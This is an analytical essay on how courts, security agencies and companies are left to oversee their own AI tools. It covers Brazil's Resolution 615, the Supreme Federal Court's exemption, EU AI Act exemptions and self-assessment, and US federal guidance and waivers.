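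A court's accountability report gets an external audit only if the court or the committee decides on one. The committee can set a deadline for correcting a fault and restrict the use of commercial tools, but its monitoring is not disciplinary. It may refer violations to an authority that can act. A court must discontinue a system with discriminatory bias it cannot remove, but this duty begins only once someone has found the bias.

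### What the courts reported

The Council surveyed courts between 6 and 18 November 2025 and published the results in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (CNJ, 2025). Fifty-one of the 57 state, labour and federal courts it approached replied, and they reported 157 AI projects. Two thirds of the courts had at least one system in operation. Google's Gemini was the most common generative model, followed by OpenAI's GPT.

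| Question | Share of courts |
|---|---|
| Automatic log when generative AI is used in decisions | 31.4% yes; 7.8% in development; 25.5% no; 35.3% "not applicable" |
| Formal guidance on personal use of generative AI | 29.4% clear; 23.5% generic; 45.1% none |
| Regular statistics on the use of AI tools | 27.5% yes |
| Formal checking of data before use | 34.6% yes; 40.4% partial; 9.6% none |
| Local AI committee | 51.0% yes; 47.1% no |

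Sixteen courts (31.4%) kept automatic logs. The share rises to about half if we exclude the eighteen courts that answered "not applicable" because they had no generative AI. But those eighteen could answer only for the systems they knew about. A judge with a private chatbot subscription can use generative AI in a court that provides none, and nearly half the courts had no formal guidance on personal use.

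IT staff filled in 78.4% of the forms. They should know whether a log exists, but they are less likely to know what judges do on their own accounts. They were also answering questions from the body that oversees their courts, which gave them a reason to present the courts favourably. But some may not have known about guidance that their court had issued. All the figures are self-reported, and the report has small inconsistencies, such as counting 43 courts with projects in one place and 44 in another. I would not rely much on differences of a few percentage points.

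The committee discussed the results on 5 December. Its minutes, CNJ's *Ata N. 2429823* (2025), record that Sinapses held 55 projects and that most projects were either unregistered or had no planned registration. At most about a third of the 157 projects in the survey were therefore in the registry. The courts had rated most of their projects low-risk. Most courts either had not yet assessed whether they complied with Resolution 615 or were still adapting to it. Many projects used confidential data, and most had no defined measures of performance or impact.

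In December 2025, the courts still had more than three months to adapt their existing projects, so an unregistered project was not necessarily a violation. The survey does not show whether they met the deadline, but the adaptation period does not fully explain why some courts had no intention of registering. Sinapses was also not new to them. A summary of the Council's 2024 survey (CNJ, 2025) had already compared courts' ratings of the platform over several years.

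It could be accurate to rate most of the projects as low-risk. Courts use a lot of software for transcription, anonymisation and sorting documents, and not all of it needs a full impact assessment. But when each court rates its own tools, and most have not checked their compliance, the ratings alone cannot show whether a court has misjudged a drafting tool. An outside team could settle much of this uncertainty by rating a random sample of the projects and comparing its ratings with the courts' own.

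A companion survey, CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), counted 92 projects in regular use and only one that a court discontinued during the period it covered. The Council took this as a sign that the projects were sustainable. That may be right, but the number of discontinued projects would also be this low if reviews hardly ever stopped a project.

These results only partly fit the expectation that institutions follow procedures in form without letting them affect decisions. In late 2025 many courts were not yet following the procedures even in form. They named shortages of specialists, money and infrastructure among their worst problems, and more than half had never taken part in the Council's technical support programme. Courts seem to have adopted tools faster than they could build the administration to supervise them, rather than deliberately evading the rules. The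 Council also collected and published results that embarrassed the judiciary, which is evidence that it doesn't simply conceal problems.

The committee responded with plans for a redesigned registry, "Sinapses 2.0", which would hold technical and governance records for systems that courts build or buy, and would replace the annual surveys with continuous updates. By December 2025 the project had a budget and a technical team. Better software would make registration easier, but courts would still supply the entries. The Council's regulatory changes in 2026 mostly concerned other matters: the amendment to the committee's membership in March, the committee's internal rules in April, and a technical note on the safe use of AI in the courts, which a CNJ bulletin recorded in July.

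### Ferrari's defence

Ferrari has been a judge for thirteen years and wrote a doctoral thesis on algorithmic discrimination in the judiciary. She defends Resolution 615, which lets judges subscribe privately to commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude when their court offers no suitable tool. She argues that judges were already using such models, that a ban would have wasted the skills they had gained, partly through courses at judicial training schools, and that violations by anyone proficient with AI would have been very hard to detect. It seemed better to permit the practice with conditions. Judges must have training, must keep sealed or confidential material out of private models unless it is anonymised or properly protected, and may not use these models for high-risk purposes.

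Ferrari is probably right about the ban, but her point about detection also applies to the conditions. If the Council cannot detect a judge's forbidden subscription, it will also struggle to detect that a judge has pasted a sealed document into a permitted one. Judges must periodically report their private use to their court's oversight office, so allowing it at least lets honest judges be open about it. In the survey, almost a quarter of courts said their licensing model was personal accounts, free or paid.

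Ferrari also argues that liability gives judges a reason to prefer their court's own tools. Under the resolution, a judge who uses a private subscription remains entirely responsible for the decision and the information in it, and she finds no equivalent provision for the court's systems. But Article 20 applies almost the same wording to generative systems that a court buys. Any difference could therefore apply only to tools that courts develop themselves, and even then a judge seems unlikely to escape responsibility for a signed judgment by blaming the court's software. The better reason to expect judges to switch is that some court tools are useful. ChatJT, which can draw on case files and the labour courts' own decisions, had more than 26,000 registered users by November 2025.

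Judges may choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped draft it, but the court's internal system must log the use automatically. Ferrari points out that Brazilian judges do not have to reveal whether they discussed a case with colleagues or which secondary sources they consulted. She argues that singling out AI would suggest a sharp division between AI-assisted and "human" decisions that does not exist in practice, and might lead the public to distrust sound judgments. The log lets the institution study and audit the use of AI without exposing individual judges to public pressure about their methods.

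She applies this to herself and does not disclose her routine use of generative AI for grammar, style and occasional brainstorming. She argues that if some judges disclosed their use and others did not, litigants would draw unreliable conclusions from the difference, so disclosure should wait for a common practice.

The comparison with colleagues has some force, but it leaves out scale. A colleague's bad advice affects the cases that the colleague hears about, while a flaw in a widely used drafting tool can affect thousands of judgments. The losing parties are among those with the best reason to look for such a flaw, but they are unlikely to look if nobody tells them that a tool was involved. Ferrari's defence therefore depends heavily on the internal log as a substitute for public disclosure, and in November 2025 only sixteen of the 51 courts reported having such a log. Automatic logging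 also works best for software that a court runs or connects to its own systems, and it is hard to see how a court could automatically log a chatbot on a judge's private account.

Judges have mostly used their discretion to stay silent about using AI. Only 5.5% systematically disclose when they use it, according to council data reported on 2 December 2026 in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026). The rules allow silence, so this is not evidence of misconduct, and the figure does not show how many of the others use AI for anything more than spelling. Official advice has reinforced the practice. In November 2026 the judges' school of Rio de Janeiro state published a manual that treats AI as usable at practically every stage of preparing a decision without expressly informing the parties, according to *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso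 de IA* (Queiroz, 2026).

In July 2026, however, the 26 appellate judges of the Amazonas state court approved a rule requiring judges and staff to declare AI use that influences the content of a decision. According to *Uso de IA na justiça do Amazonas precisará ser declarado* (Júnior, 2026), the declaration goes into the court's case-management system, and anyone who omits it can face a warning or disciplinary proceedings. The rule exempts AI use for text correction, formatting, translation, organisational summaries and drafts of routine procedural orders.

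The Amazonas rule addresses two of Ferrari's objections. It creates a common practice within a court, so the result does not depend on which judge hears the case. It also distinguishes polishing a text from shaping a decision, so most of her own uses would probably need no declaration, although brainstorming might. The judges who adopted the rule accepted a burden that the Council had not imposed, which is a counterexample to the idea that a court left to regulate itself will always choose the lightest rule available.

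### What outsiders can set in motion

Critics have paid particular attention to how much the scheme leaves to the courts themselves. Monteiro and Lins, in *Governança Algorítmica no Judiciário*, consider Resolution 615 a relevant attempt to regulate AI but find that it has gaps and lacks binding technical structures. In *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário*, an October 2026 column for the legal news site JOTA, Brochado and Soares linked transparency to impact assessment and the limits of judicial self-regulation.

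Under the resolution, there is normally no impact assessment if a court rates its own system low-risk. The bar and prosecutors have a right to see assessments and to petition the committee when there are signs that a system has violated fundamental rights. But a litigant who does not know that the judge used AI will struggle to provide such signs. Each of these rights therefore depends on a choice an insider has already made, such as rating a system high-risk, writing a report or mentioning the tool in a judgment.

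Suppose a court's drafting program tends to understate damages for people who represent themselves. The court has rated the program low-risk, and the judges who use it do not mention it. A public defender may notice that awards seem low, but has no easy way to connect this with a particular program, and would have to do so before asking for an audit. If asked, the committee could order one, and might well do so.

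Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), argue that decisive stages of judging still escape control under the resolution. The resolution's annex lists summarising documents and finding relevant precedents as low-risk, provided that a human supervises. A judge can correct a bad sentence in a draft by reading it. But if a summary leaves out a tenant's receipt, or a search misses a precedent that would have helped her, nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing. The judge would have to go back to the file, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. With 80 million cases pending, judges are unlikely to always do so.

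Judicial independence is a good reason to keep litigants from controlling judges' tools, which counts against the obvious remedy of giving outsiders votes on the committee. Prosecutors are a party in criminal cases, and lawyers and public defenders argue before the judges whose tools they would regulate. Giving a prosecutors' association a vote on the software that summarises defence evidence would threaten a fair trial more than many of the risks in the annex.

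It is a much weaker reason to keep them from having the tools examined. The Council could let the bar or the public defenders trigger an audit by a university or another body that neither they nor the courts control. It could publish the results without giving the auditors access to pending judgments. A first examination of a suspicious system would then no longer require the agreement of the institution using it, though a court might still not act on the findings.

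The committee's 2026 rules are a small step in this direction. Its president may summarily shelve some requests, but needs the committee's agreement to shelve those from prosecutors, public defenders, the bar or federal agencies. These bodies can therefore make the committee discuss a system that worries them, but the court or the committee's voting members still decide whether anyone audits it.

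## Supreme courts, security agencies and waivers: who the rules leave out

Brazil's National Council of Justice makes policy for 91 courts, including four superior courts. According to Barroso and Mello (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, only the Supreme Federal Court is outside its supervision. The court's president also heads the Council, and Luís Roberto Barroso held both posts until September 2025. During his term, the Council issued Resolution 615, which did not bind the Supreme Federal Court.

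### What the court uses AI for

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) issued 115,563 opinions in 2024, while the US Supreme Court issued 60, according to *Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026). That is more than 10,000 for each of the STF's eleven justices, or nearly thirty a day including weekends. Staff must do much of this work, and software has done some of it since 2018.

The court developed its first AI tool, Victor, with the University of Brasília. Victor reads appeals, including scanned ones, and suggests to a clerk which of 27 common legal issues each one raises. Once the STF has ruled on one of these issues, lower courts apply the ruling to every case that raises it, and the STF can send back appeals that raise it without hearing them. The court reported that Victor was 95% accurate and saved about 22,000 working hours every six months. At that accuracy, Victor would make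 about 1,000 wrong suggestions in 20,000 appeals, which clerks would have to catch.

Belli and colleagues expect such tools to change the clerk's task from identifying which issue, if any, an appeal raises to checking whether it raises the issue the tool displays. They think a human is well suited to this check. It is quicker, but it gives the clerk less reason to notice that an appeal raises something new.

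VitorIA, which the court launched in 2023, groups similar cases without a preset list, so it can also help the court find new issues to settle for the whole country. RAFA, which dates from 2022, only labels cases by the United Nations development goals they relate to. The court's first generative tool, MARIA, came at the end of 2024. A private company built it under a contract that gives the court the source code. MARIA's announced tasks were to summarise justices' votes, summarise the facts in appeals, and prepare a first analysis of complaints that rely on one of the court's established precedents.

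MARIA can also draft decisions. Barroso chose not to release this function while he was president because he thought it was not ready and lacked a rigorous code of ethics. Barroso and Mello add that using AI this way will one day be inevitable. No outside body could have ordered the court to hold the function back, and the court's workload was a strong reason to release it. His choice suggests that institutions sometimes accept burdensome limits without outside pressure. But the limit depended on one person's judgement, and his successors can reverse it.

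### A ruling about its own supervisor

Resolution 615 does not explain why the STF is exempt. Commentators say the resolution does not cover the court. Tamer (2025), in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, writes that the STF lies outside the regulatory field of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (the Council). However, Article 1 applies the rules to the judiciary without making an exception for the STF, in both the Council's Portuguese text and the English translation. The constitution also lists the STF first among the judiciary's bodies and gives the Council control over the judiciary's administration and finances. These texts alone would probably lead a reader to conclude that the resolution covered the STF.

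The exemption comes from the court's own ruling in ADI 3367, in April 2005. A national association of judges had asked the STF to strike down the new Council, arguing among other things that a supervisory body with outside members violated the separation of powers. The majority, following Justice Cezar Peluso, upheld the Council, noting that its powers were administrative, that most of its members were judges and that the STF could review its decisions. But they also held that the Council had no authority over the STF or its justices. In their view, the Council ranked below the court because the constitution made the STF the judiciary's highest body and let it review the Council's actions.

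This reasoning has some force, since a body might hesitate to criticise a court that can annul its decisions. But the power to review a body's decisions does not normally exempt a court from that body's supervision. Fire inspectors, for example, still inspect courthouses even though courts can annul their orders. The ruling also weakens the argument that the exemption protects judicial independence, because the STF found the Council's supervision compatible with the independence of every other judge in Brazil, which leaves the STF's rank as the main basis for its exemption.

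In September 2024, in a case that arose from a proceeding before the Council, an STF panel accepted that courts may use AI if judges and staff remain personally responsible for decisions issued in their names. The rule is sensible, but the STF was ruling on its own practice, as it had been using AI for six years.

### The rules it has set for itself

Barroso and Mello write that the STF has adopted standards similar to the Council's and that ideas pass naturally between the two. This is plausible, since the same person heads both, but the court is free to depart from those standards. It does not appear to have issued dedicated AI rules comparable to Resolution 615. Its president issued a general privacy policy, *Resolução 759, de 17 de dezembro de 2021* (2021), and a governance policy followed the next year.

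The STF's governance policy, *Resolução nº 780, de 01 de julho de 2022* (2022), assigns decisions about adopting AI to an executive committee made up of the court's director-general, the secretary-general of the presidency and the president's chief of staff. The committee holds regular meetings every four months. The clause granting this power lists AI alongside modernised systems and automated procedures, and does not require a separate risk assessment.

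The original policy also required the full court to approve the projects with the greatest effect on its judicial work, technology or finances. An amendment in May 2025 revoked this requirement, and the president now decides which matters the justices consider together in administrative session. Releasing MARIA's drafting function would probably have needed the justices' approval under the old text, but the president and three officials could now release it without asking them. Judicial independence also protects each judge from the head of the court, and the court's exemption from outside supervision does not provide that protection.

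The same amendment removed the head of internal audit from a committee that advises on governance. That may have been an improvement, because auditors should not help run what they audit.

The STF faces some outside checks. The Senate can try a justice for serious misconduct, but such a trial is poorly suited to correcting a faulty classifier. The Federal Court of Accounts, an audit body that assists Congress, can examine administration in all three branches of government. It could reasonably ask what MARIA cost and whether the supplier delivered what it promised. It would have more difficulty asking whether MARIA's summaries favour one kind of litigant, because that comes closer to how the STF decides cases.

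Researchers have supplied some evidence, but they depend heavily on what the court lets them see. They wrote several academic papers about Victor. The court then moved its AI work to a unit under the presidency, which Belli and colleagues suggest may be why less information is available about VitorIA. Macedo's University of Brasília dissertation lists a lack of fully transparent data governance and dependence on foreign technology among the court's problems.

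The most useful outside test is Burgos (2026), *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, another dissertation from the same university. Lawyers use headnotes, the short summaries at the top of judgments, to find and cite cases. Burgos took seventeen constitutional cases published between August and December 2024 and used ten criteria to compare MARIA's unedited headnotes with human-written ones for the same cases. MARIA's headnotes were about as faithful to the judgments as the human-written ones and contained one factual hallucination. They also had recurring weaknesses in communication, and Burgos concluded that human review should remain mandatory.

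One hallucination in seventeen is only somewhat reassuring, because a sample that small is compatible with a true rate well below 1% or above 25%. The tests also covered only headnotes and left out the summaries of facts in appeals, where an omission could do more harm to a litigant. Still, an outsider produced evidence about a supreme court's AI tool, and nobody seriously thinks this threatened the justices' independence.

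### Europe's judicial exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if courts use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Under the Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, checks whether EU institutions comply and can fine them if they don't. Article 74(9) exempts the Court of Justice of the European Union from this supervision when it is "acting in its judicial capacity". The Court must still meet the Act's requirements when it uses a high-risk tool to help decide cases, but the Act names no outside authority to check that it does.

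The exception follows older data protection law. Article 55(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prevents national data protection authorities from supervising what courts do with personal data in their judicial capacity, and a parallel regulation places the same limit on the Supervisor's oversight of the Court of Justice. The scope of these exemptions depends on what counts as judicial capacity, which the Court considered in 2022 in Case C-245/20, *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

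The case began at the Dutch Council of State, which also serves as a high administrative court. After a hearing in 2018, two people noticed that a journalist had documents from their case containing their personal details. The court routinely lent such papers to reporters for the day. The two people complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which replied that it had no power over the court. When they challenged that decision, a Dutch judge asked the Court of Justice whether giving documents to the press was a judicial activity.

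The Court held that the exemption covered helping journalists report on a case. The exemption applied not only to data handled in deciding a particular case, but to any processing in the course of courts' judicial activity if outside supervision could, directly or indirectly, influence judges' independence or weigh on their decisions.

The result is defensible, since an authority that could penalise a court for its press policy would gain some control over open justice. But the test is broad when applied to AI. The exemption clearly covers a tool that drafts judgments and clearly excludes payroll software. Programs that assign cases to judges or transcribe hearings are harder to classify, because either could affect a judgment, and a court could argue that inspecting them might indirectly influence its decisions. A court that wants to avoid inspection therefore has a reason to describe a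 tool as close to judging. Brazil's Resolution 615 creates the opposite incentive, because a lower court avoids the heavier duties if it describes a tool as merely supporting the judge.

EU legislators intended courts to have some supervision despite these exemptions. The preamble to the GDPR suggests giving the task to special bodies within the judicial system, and the Dutch authority had passed the complaint to a commission that the administrative courts had set up. The Court of Justice created its own mechanism in 2019. Its registrar handles complaints about personal data first, and a committee of three judges or advocates general (members who advise on cases) can then review the outcome. People can complain through this mechanism, but it is not an external check because the Court chooses the committee from its own members.

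In both Brazil and the EU, the highest court helped decide how far courts are exempt from outside supervision. The STF played a larger part, because it read an exemption for itself into a constitution that did not state one. In the EU, legislators wrote the exemption and the Court of Justice only interpreted it, in a dispute about Dutch judges. But the same phrase limits the Supervisor's power over the Court of Justice, so the Court's broad reading also favoured its own judges.

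Neither court could easily have avoided this, since some institution has to have the final say. Legislators could probably respond more easily in the EU than in Brazil. EU legislators could narrow the exemption by amending a regulation, although the Court would still decide whether the new version respected judicial independence. Brazil's Congress would probably need a constitutional amendment, and the STF can strike down even an amendment if it finds a violation of the separation of powers.

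### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

The US federal courts have relied on advice about using AI. On 31 July 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts circulated interim guidance from a judicial task force. The Office supports the lower federal courts, while the Supreme Court runs its own administration. The guidance allows judges and staff to experiment with AI but warns them against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. It recommends that they verify anything an AI tool produces and encourages each court to write its own policy.

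Two federal judges had withdrawn faulty orders earlier that month. In New Jersey, lawyers told Judge Julien Neals that his opinion in a securities case misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained made-up quotations. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in education. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate replaced it with a corrected order that had the same effect. When the state asked for an explanation, he blamed clerical errors and declined to explain further.

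Both judges gave a fuller explanation in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT in violation of his chambers' policy. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review and described new safeguards.

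The parties therefore found the errors, and a senator's questions brought out the cause. These outsiders did not have to tell a judge how to decide a case. The parties could find the errors because invented quotations are easy to check against the originals. It would have been much harder for them to notice that an AI summary had left out a document.

A senator's letter is also a poor substitute for routine supervision, because politicians can choose which judges to question and may pick those whose rulings they dislike. A rule requiring judges to explain any order they withdraw because of AI errors would apply to every judge and give politicians less reason to get involved.

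### Security agencies

Governments justify exempting security agencies by citing the need for secrecy. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private contractor. It also does not affect member states' national security powers.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act does not apply to a face-recognition system that an intelligence service uses only to track foreign spies, but it does apply if the police borrow the system to look for shoplifters. Enforcing this rule requires somebody outside the agencies to know that the police borrowed the system. The Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about communications data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But the ruling helps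 only people who know enough to bring a case, and the targets of secret surveillance usually do not.

Secrecy is a good reason to restrict who sees the evidence, but a weaker reason to have no outside examiner. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and other current or former senior judges approve surveillance warrants, inspect the intelligence agencies and publish reports that leave out secret details. The prime minister appoints them but cannot normally dismiss them without a vote of both houses of Parliament. Similar scrutiny could cover the AI systems that agencies use to search the data they collect.

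The American equivalent has proved fragile. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programmes and gave its members access to classified information. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of them, leaving the board without the quorum it needed for much of its work. Even with good access, an examiner is a weak check on executive agencies if the head of the executive can dismiss it at will.

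### Waivers

A waiver lets an official set a rule aside in a particular case without repealing it. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how US federal agencies use AI. It calls a use "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For these uses an agency must, among other things, test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements. The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems.

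Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a specific system. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. For example, a waiver could be quite reasonable for an AI system that prioritises requests for help after a hurricane, because a full round of testing might take until most of the victims had found help elsewhere.

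The officer who decides on a waiver works for the agency that wants it. The memorandum also makes the officer responsible for promoting the agency's adoption of AI, so the person who decides whether a safeguard is too great an obstacle has a professional interest in waiving it. The agency also largely decides which of its uses are high-impact.

Waivers come with some safeguards against abuse. The officer must track them, review them every year and report them to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, or state that they have none. This is better than the situation at the STF, which can adopt a tool without explaining to anyone why it skipped a particular test. But the Office of Management and Budget belongs to the same executive branch as the agencies, and it mainly receives reports of waivers rather than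 approving them in advance.

A statement that an agency has no waivers can also mislead. The agency may have met every requirement, or it may have decided that few of its systems are high-impact and so have little to waive. To tell which, outsiders need to check the agency's inventory of AI systems as well as its waivers, but agencies have had trouble producing reliable inventories. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventories of twenty agencies in December 2023 and found that only five gave comprehensive information, while the other fifteen had incomplete or inaccurate data. This was before M-25-21, and agencies may have improved since.

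### How far independence reaches

The argument for exempting courts to protect their independence is most persuasive when the supervisor appears before the judges it would supervise, as Brazil's prosecutors and lawyers do. The European Data Protection Supervisor is also regularly a party at the Court of Justice. In September 2025, for example, the Court decided the Supervisor's appeal in a dispute with the EU's bank resolution authority over what counts as personal data. If the Supervisor could also order the Court to stop using a research tool, the opposing party in such a case might reasonably wonder whether the judges felt any pressure.

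But judges' tools can also threaten their independence. A model that a private company trained abroad may lead a judge towards certain precedents without anyone intending it, and the judge may never find out. Macedo found that AI in the courts depended heavily on private products such as GPT-4 and Copilot. Courts that care about outside influence on their decisions therefore have reason to want these products tested thoroughly. Supreme courts have another reason, because no higher court can correct their mistakes.

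Supervision by other judges avoids giving power to litigants or politicians, and judges understand which errors matter in a case. It works better for ordinary courts than for a supreme court, whose natural peers are either its own members or judges whose decisions it reviews. Retired justices or judges from another country could supervise it instead, but they might share many of its assumptions about good judging, so a review panel would benefit from including some non-lawyers.

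Publishing data about AI tools interferes with judges least, because it gives nobody authority over them. A court could publish which tools it uses, what it uses them for, their error rates and how often staff reject their suggestions. If clerks accepted 99.9% of Victor's suggestions when it was right only 95% of the time, they would be missing errors. But the court would still produce the figures itself, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had measured the right things.

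Auditors in many countries already examine courts' spending without commenting on their judgments. This kind of review, limited to administration, suits contracts, security and data protection. It is less suitable for the tools that matter most to litigants, because selecting precedents or summarising evidence is close to the judicial work that reviewers must avoid.

None of these alternatives is enough alone, but a supreme court could combine them in an independent audit, which would also suit Brazil's lower courts. The auditors could test the court's AI tools on closed cases and publish the results, and the court would decide how to respond. It could still ignore a bad result, but the public would be able to see that it had.

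This would take the STF little effort, because Burgos has already run a small test of this kind on published decisions. A sample of 300 cases would narrow the uncertainty about MARIA's hallucination rate to a few percentage points, and the court publishes far more decisions than that every year.

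## Laws that let companies classify and certify their own AI

For most systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, the provider decides whether it has met the Act's requirements. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, does most of its own checking, even though it has no judicial independence or state secrets to protect.

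An annex to the Act lists eight areas in which AI is high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, providers in every listed area except biometrics use "internal control", a procedure with no outside assessor.

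### One recruitment tool from design to sale

Suppose a company in Rotterdam builds a tool that reads CVs and scores applicants for a warehouse job out of 100. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The company must therefore manage the tool's risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and instructions, build in logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products.

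Few of these requirements set numerical thresholds. If tests show that the tool gives low scores to people with career gaps, and that this affects more women than men, the company can retrain it and test again, but at some point it has to stop. The Act allows the tool on the market once the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", and the company makes that judgement.

Internal control has three steps, set out in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool complies. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

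The company will already have tested the tool as part of managing its risks, and these steps don't require anyone to repeat the tests. If the test on career gaps included too few women, an employee checking the documentation might notice, but only if the documentation gives the numbers and the employee thinks to question them.

Next the company signs a declaration of conformity, which states that the tool meets the requirements and makes the company responsible for that statement. It must keep the declaration for ten years. It also adds the CE mark, which appears on products such as toys and kettles. If the company supplies the tool only as software, the mark is digital. Once the company has registered itself and the tool in an EU database, it can start selling the tool, and no authority has to read any of these documents first.

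A national market surveillance authority can later demand the documentation, order the company to correct or withdraw the tool, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority, but she would need some reason to suspect the tool. Until an authority intervenes, the company alone classifies the tool, produces the evidence and judges whether it complies.

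Companies also have some influence over the rules. European standards bodies are turning the Act's broad requirements into detailed technical standards, and industry experts do much of the drafting. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply.

### The systems that need an outside assessor

Biometric systems, such as software that recognises faces or infers emotions, are the only ones on the list that may need an outside assessor. A provider that has fully applied the relevant standards can choose internal control, which means assessing the system itself. If no standards exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, the provider must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The provider can usually choose which one, but if the system is for the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions, the market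 surveillance authority does the assessment.

Without standards, therefore, the maker of a face-recognition system must go to an outside assessor, while the maker of a recruitment tool interprets the legal requirements on its own.

AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure that already applies to the product, which for many medical devices involves an outside assessor called a notified body. The 2026 amendments confirmed that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require an outside assessor. A manufacturer can still assess itself where product law allows it, provided it has applied standards that also cover the AI requirements.

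EU legislators explained in the Act's preamble why they relied on self-assessment. In their view, professional certifiers had experience in product safety, but systems such as recruitment tools posed different kinds of risk. They therefore thought it appropriate to limit outside assessment, at least at first. The European Commission had made a similar argument when it proposed the Act in 2021, writing that expertise in auditing AI was "only now being accumulated".

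The argument was reasonable at the time, because an assessor who can test a lift cable can't necessarily test a CV scorer for bias. A compulsory assessment by someone unqualified could be worse than none, because it would reassure buyers without good reason. Capacity was also a concern. In 2023 the EU had to postpone deadlines under its medical device rules, partly because it had too few notified bodies to handle the work.

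But a shortage of assessors is a reason to delay outside assessment, and the Act does little to end the shortage in areas such as recruitment, because few people will train as assessors if no law requires anyone to hire them. The Commission can move the other seven areas to outside assessment without a new act of Parliament, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have trouble judging how well internal control has worked if most of the evidence comes from providers who assessed themselves.

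### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

A provider can avoid internal control by concluding that its system is not high-risk, even though it falls in a listed area. The European Commission's *Article 6* allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

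A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption does not cover it. Profiling includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's likely performance at work. The Rotterdam company's scoring tool does this and therefore cannot qualify.

The company's other products are harder to classify. A program that copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table probably performs a narrow procedural task. A program that condenses each application into a paragraph for the recruiter might count as performing a preparatory task, but an applicant may miss out on the job if the summary omits their forklift licence. A program that lists the "most relevant experience" first has arguably begun to evaluate people. The company can influence the classification by how it describes the product, as Brazilian courts can with their drafting tools.

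A provider can claim the exemption without approval, but it must document its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in the EU database and hand over the documentation if a national authority asks. An authority that suspects a mistake can reassess the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the requirements.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. It missed that date and consulted on a draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. Good examples would leave providers less room to choose convenient classifications, although providers would still apply the examples themselves.

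### The 2026 amendments

The requirements for recruitment tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, came into force and postponed them by sixteen months. Legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected.

| Subject | Original Act | After the amendments |
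|---|---|---|
| Start date for high-risk systems in the listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start date for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Database entry for a listed system that its provider considers not high-risk | Includes a summary of the reasons and the countries of sale | Omits both |
| Simplified technical documentation | Small and medium-sized companies | Also "small mid-caps", the next size up |
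| Simplified quality management | Only the smallest companies | All small and medium-sized companies |

The delay can exempt some systems for longer than sixteen months, because the requirements do not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. If the Rotterdam company sells one copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without going through internal control. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Software changes often, so many tools will lose the exemption, but the company makes the first judgement about whether a change is significant. Retraining the tool to remove a bias could count as a significant change, which would give the company a reason not to fix it.

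In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers who claimed the exemption should no longer have to register. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would reduce accountability and encourage unjustified claims. Legislators kept the duty to register, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the registration entry.

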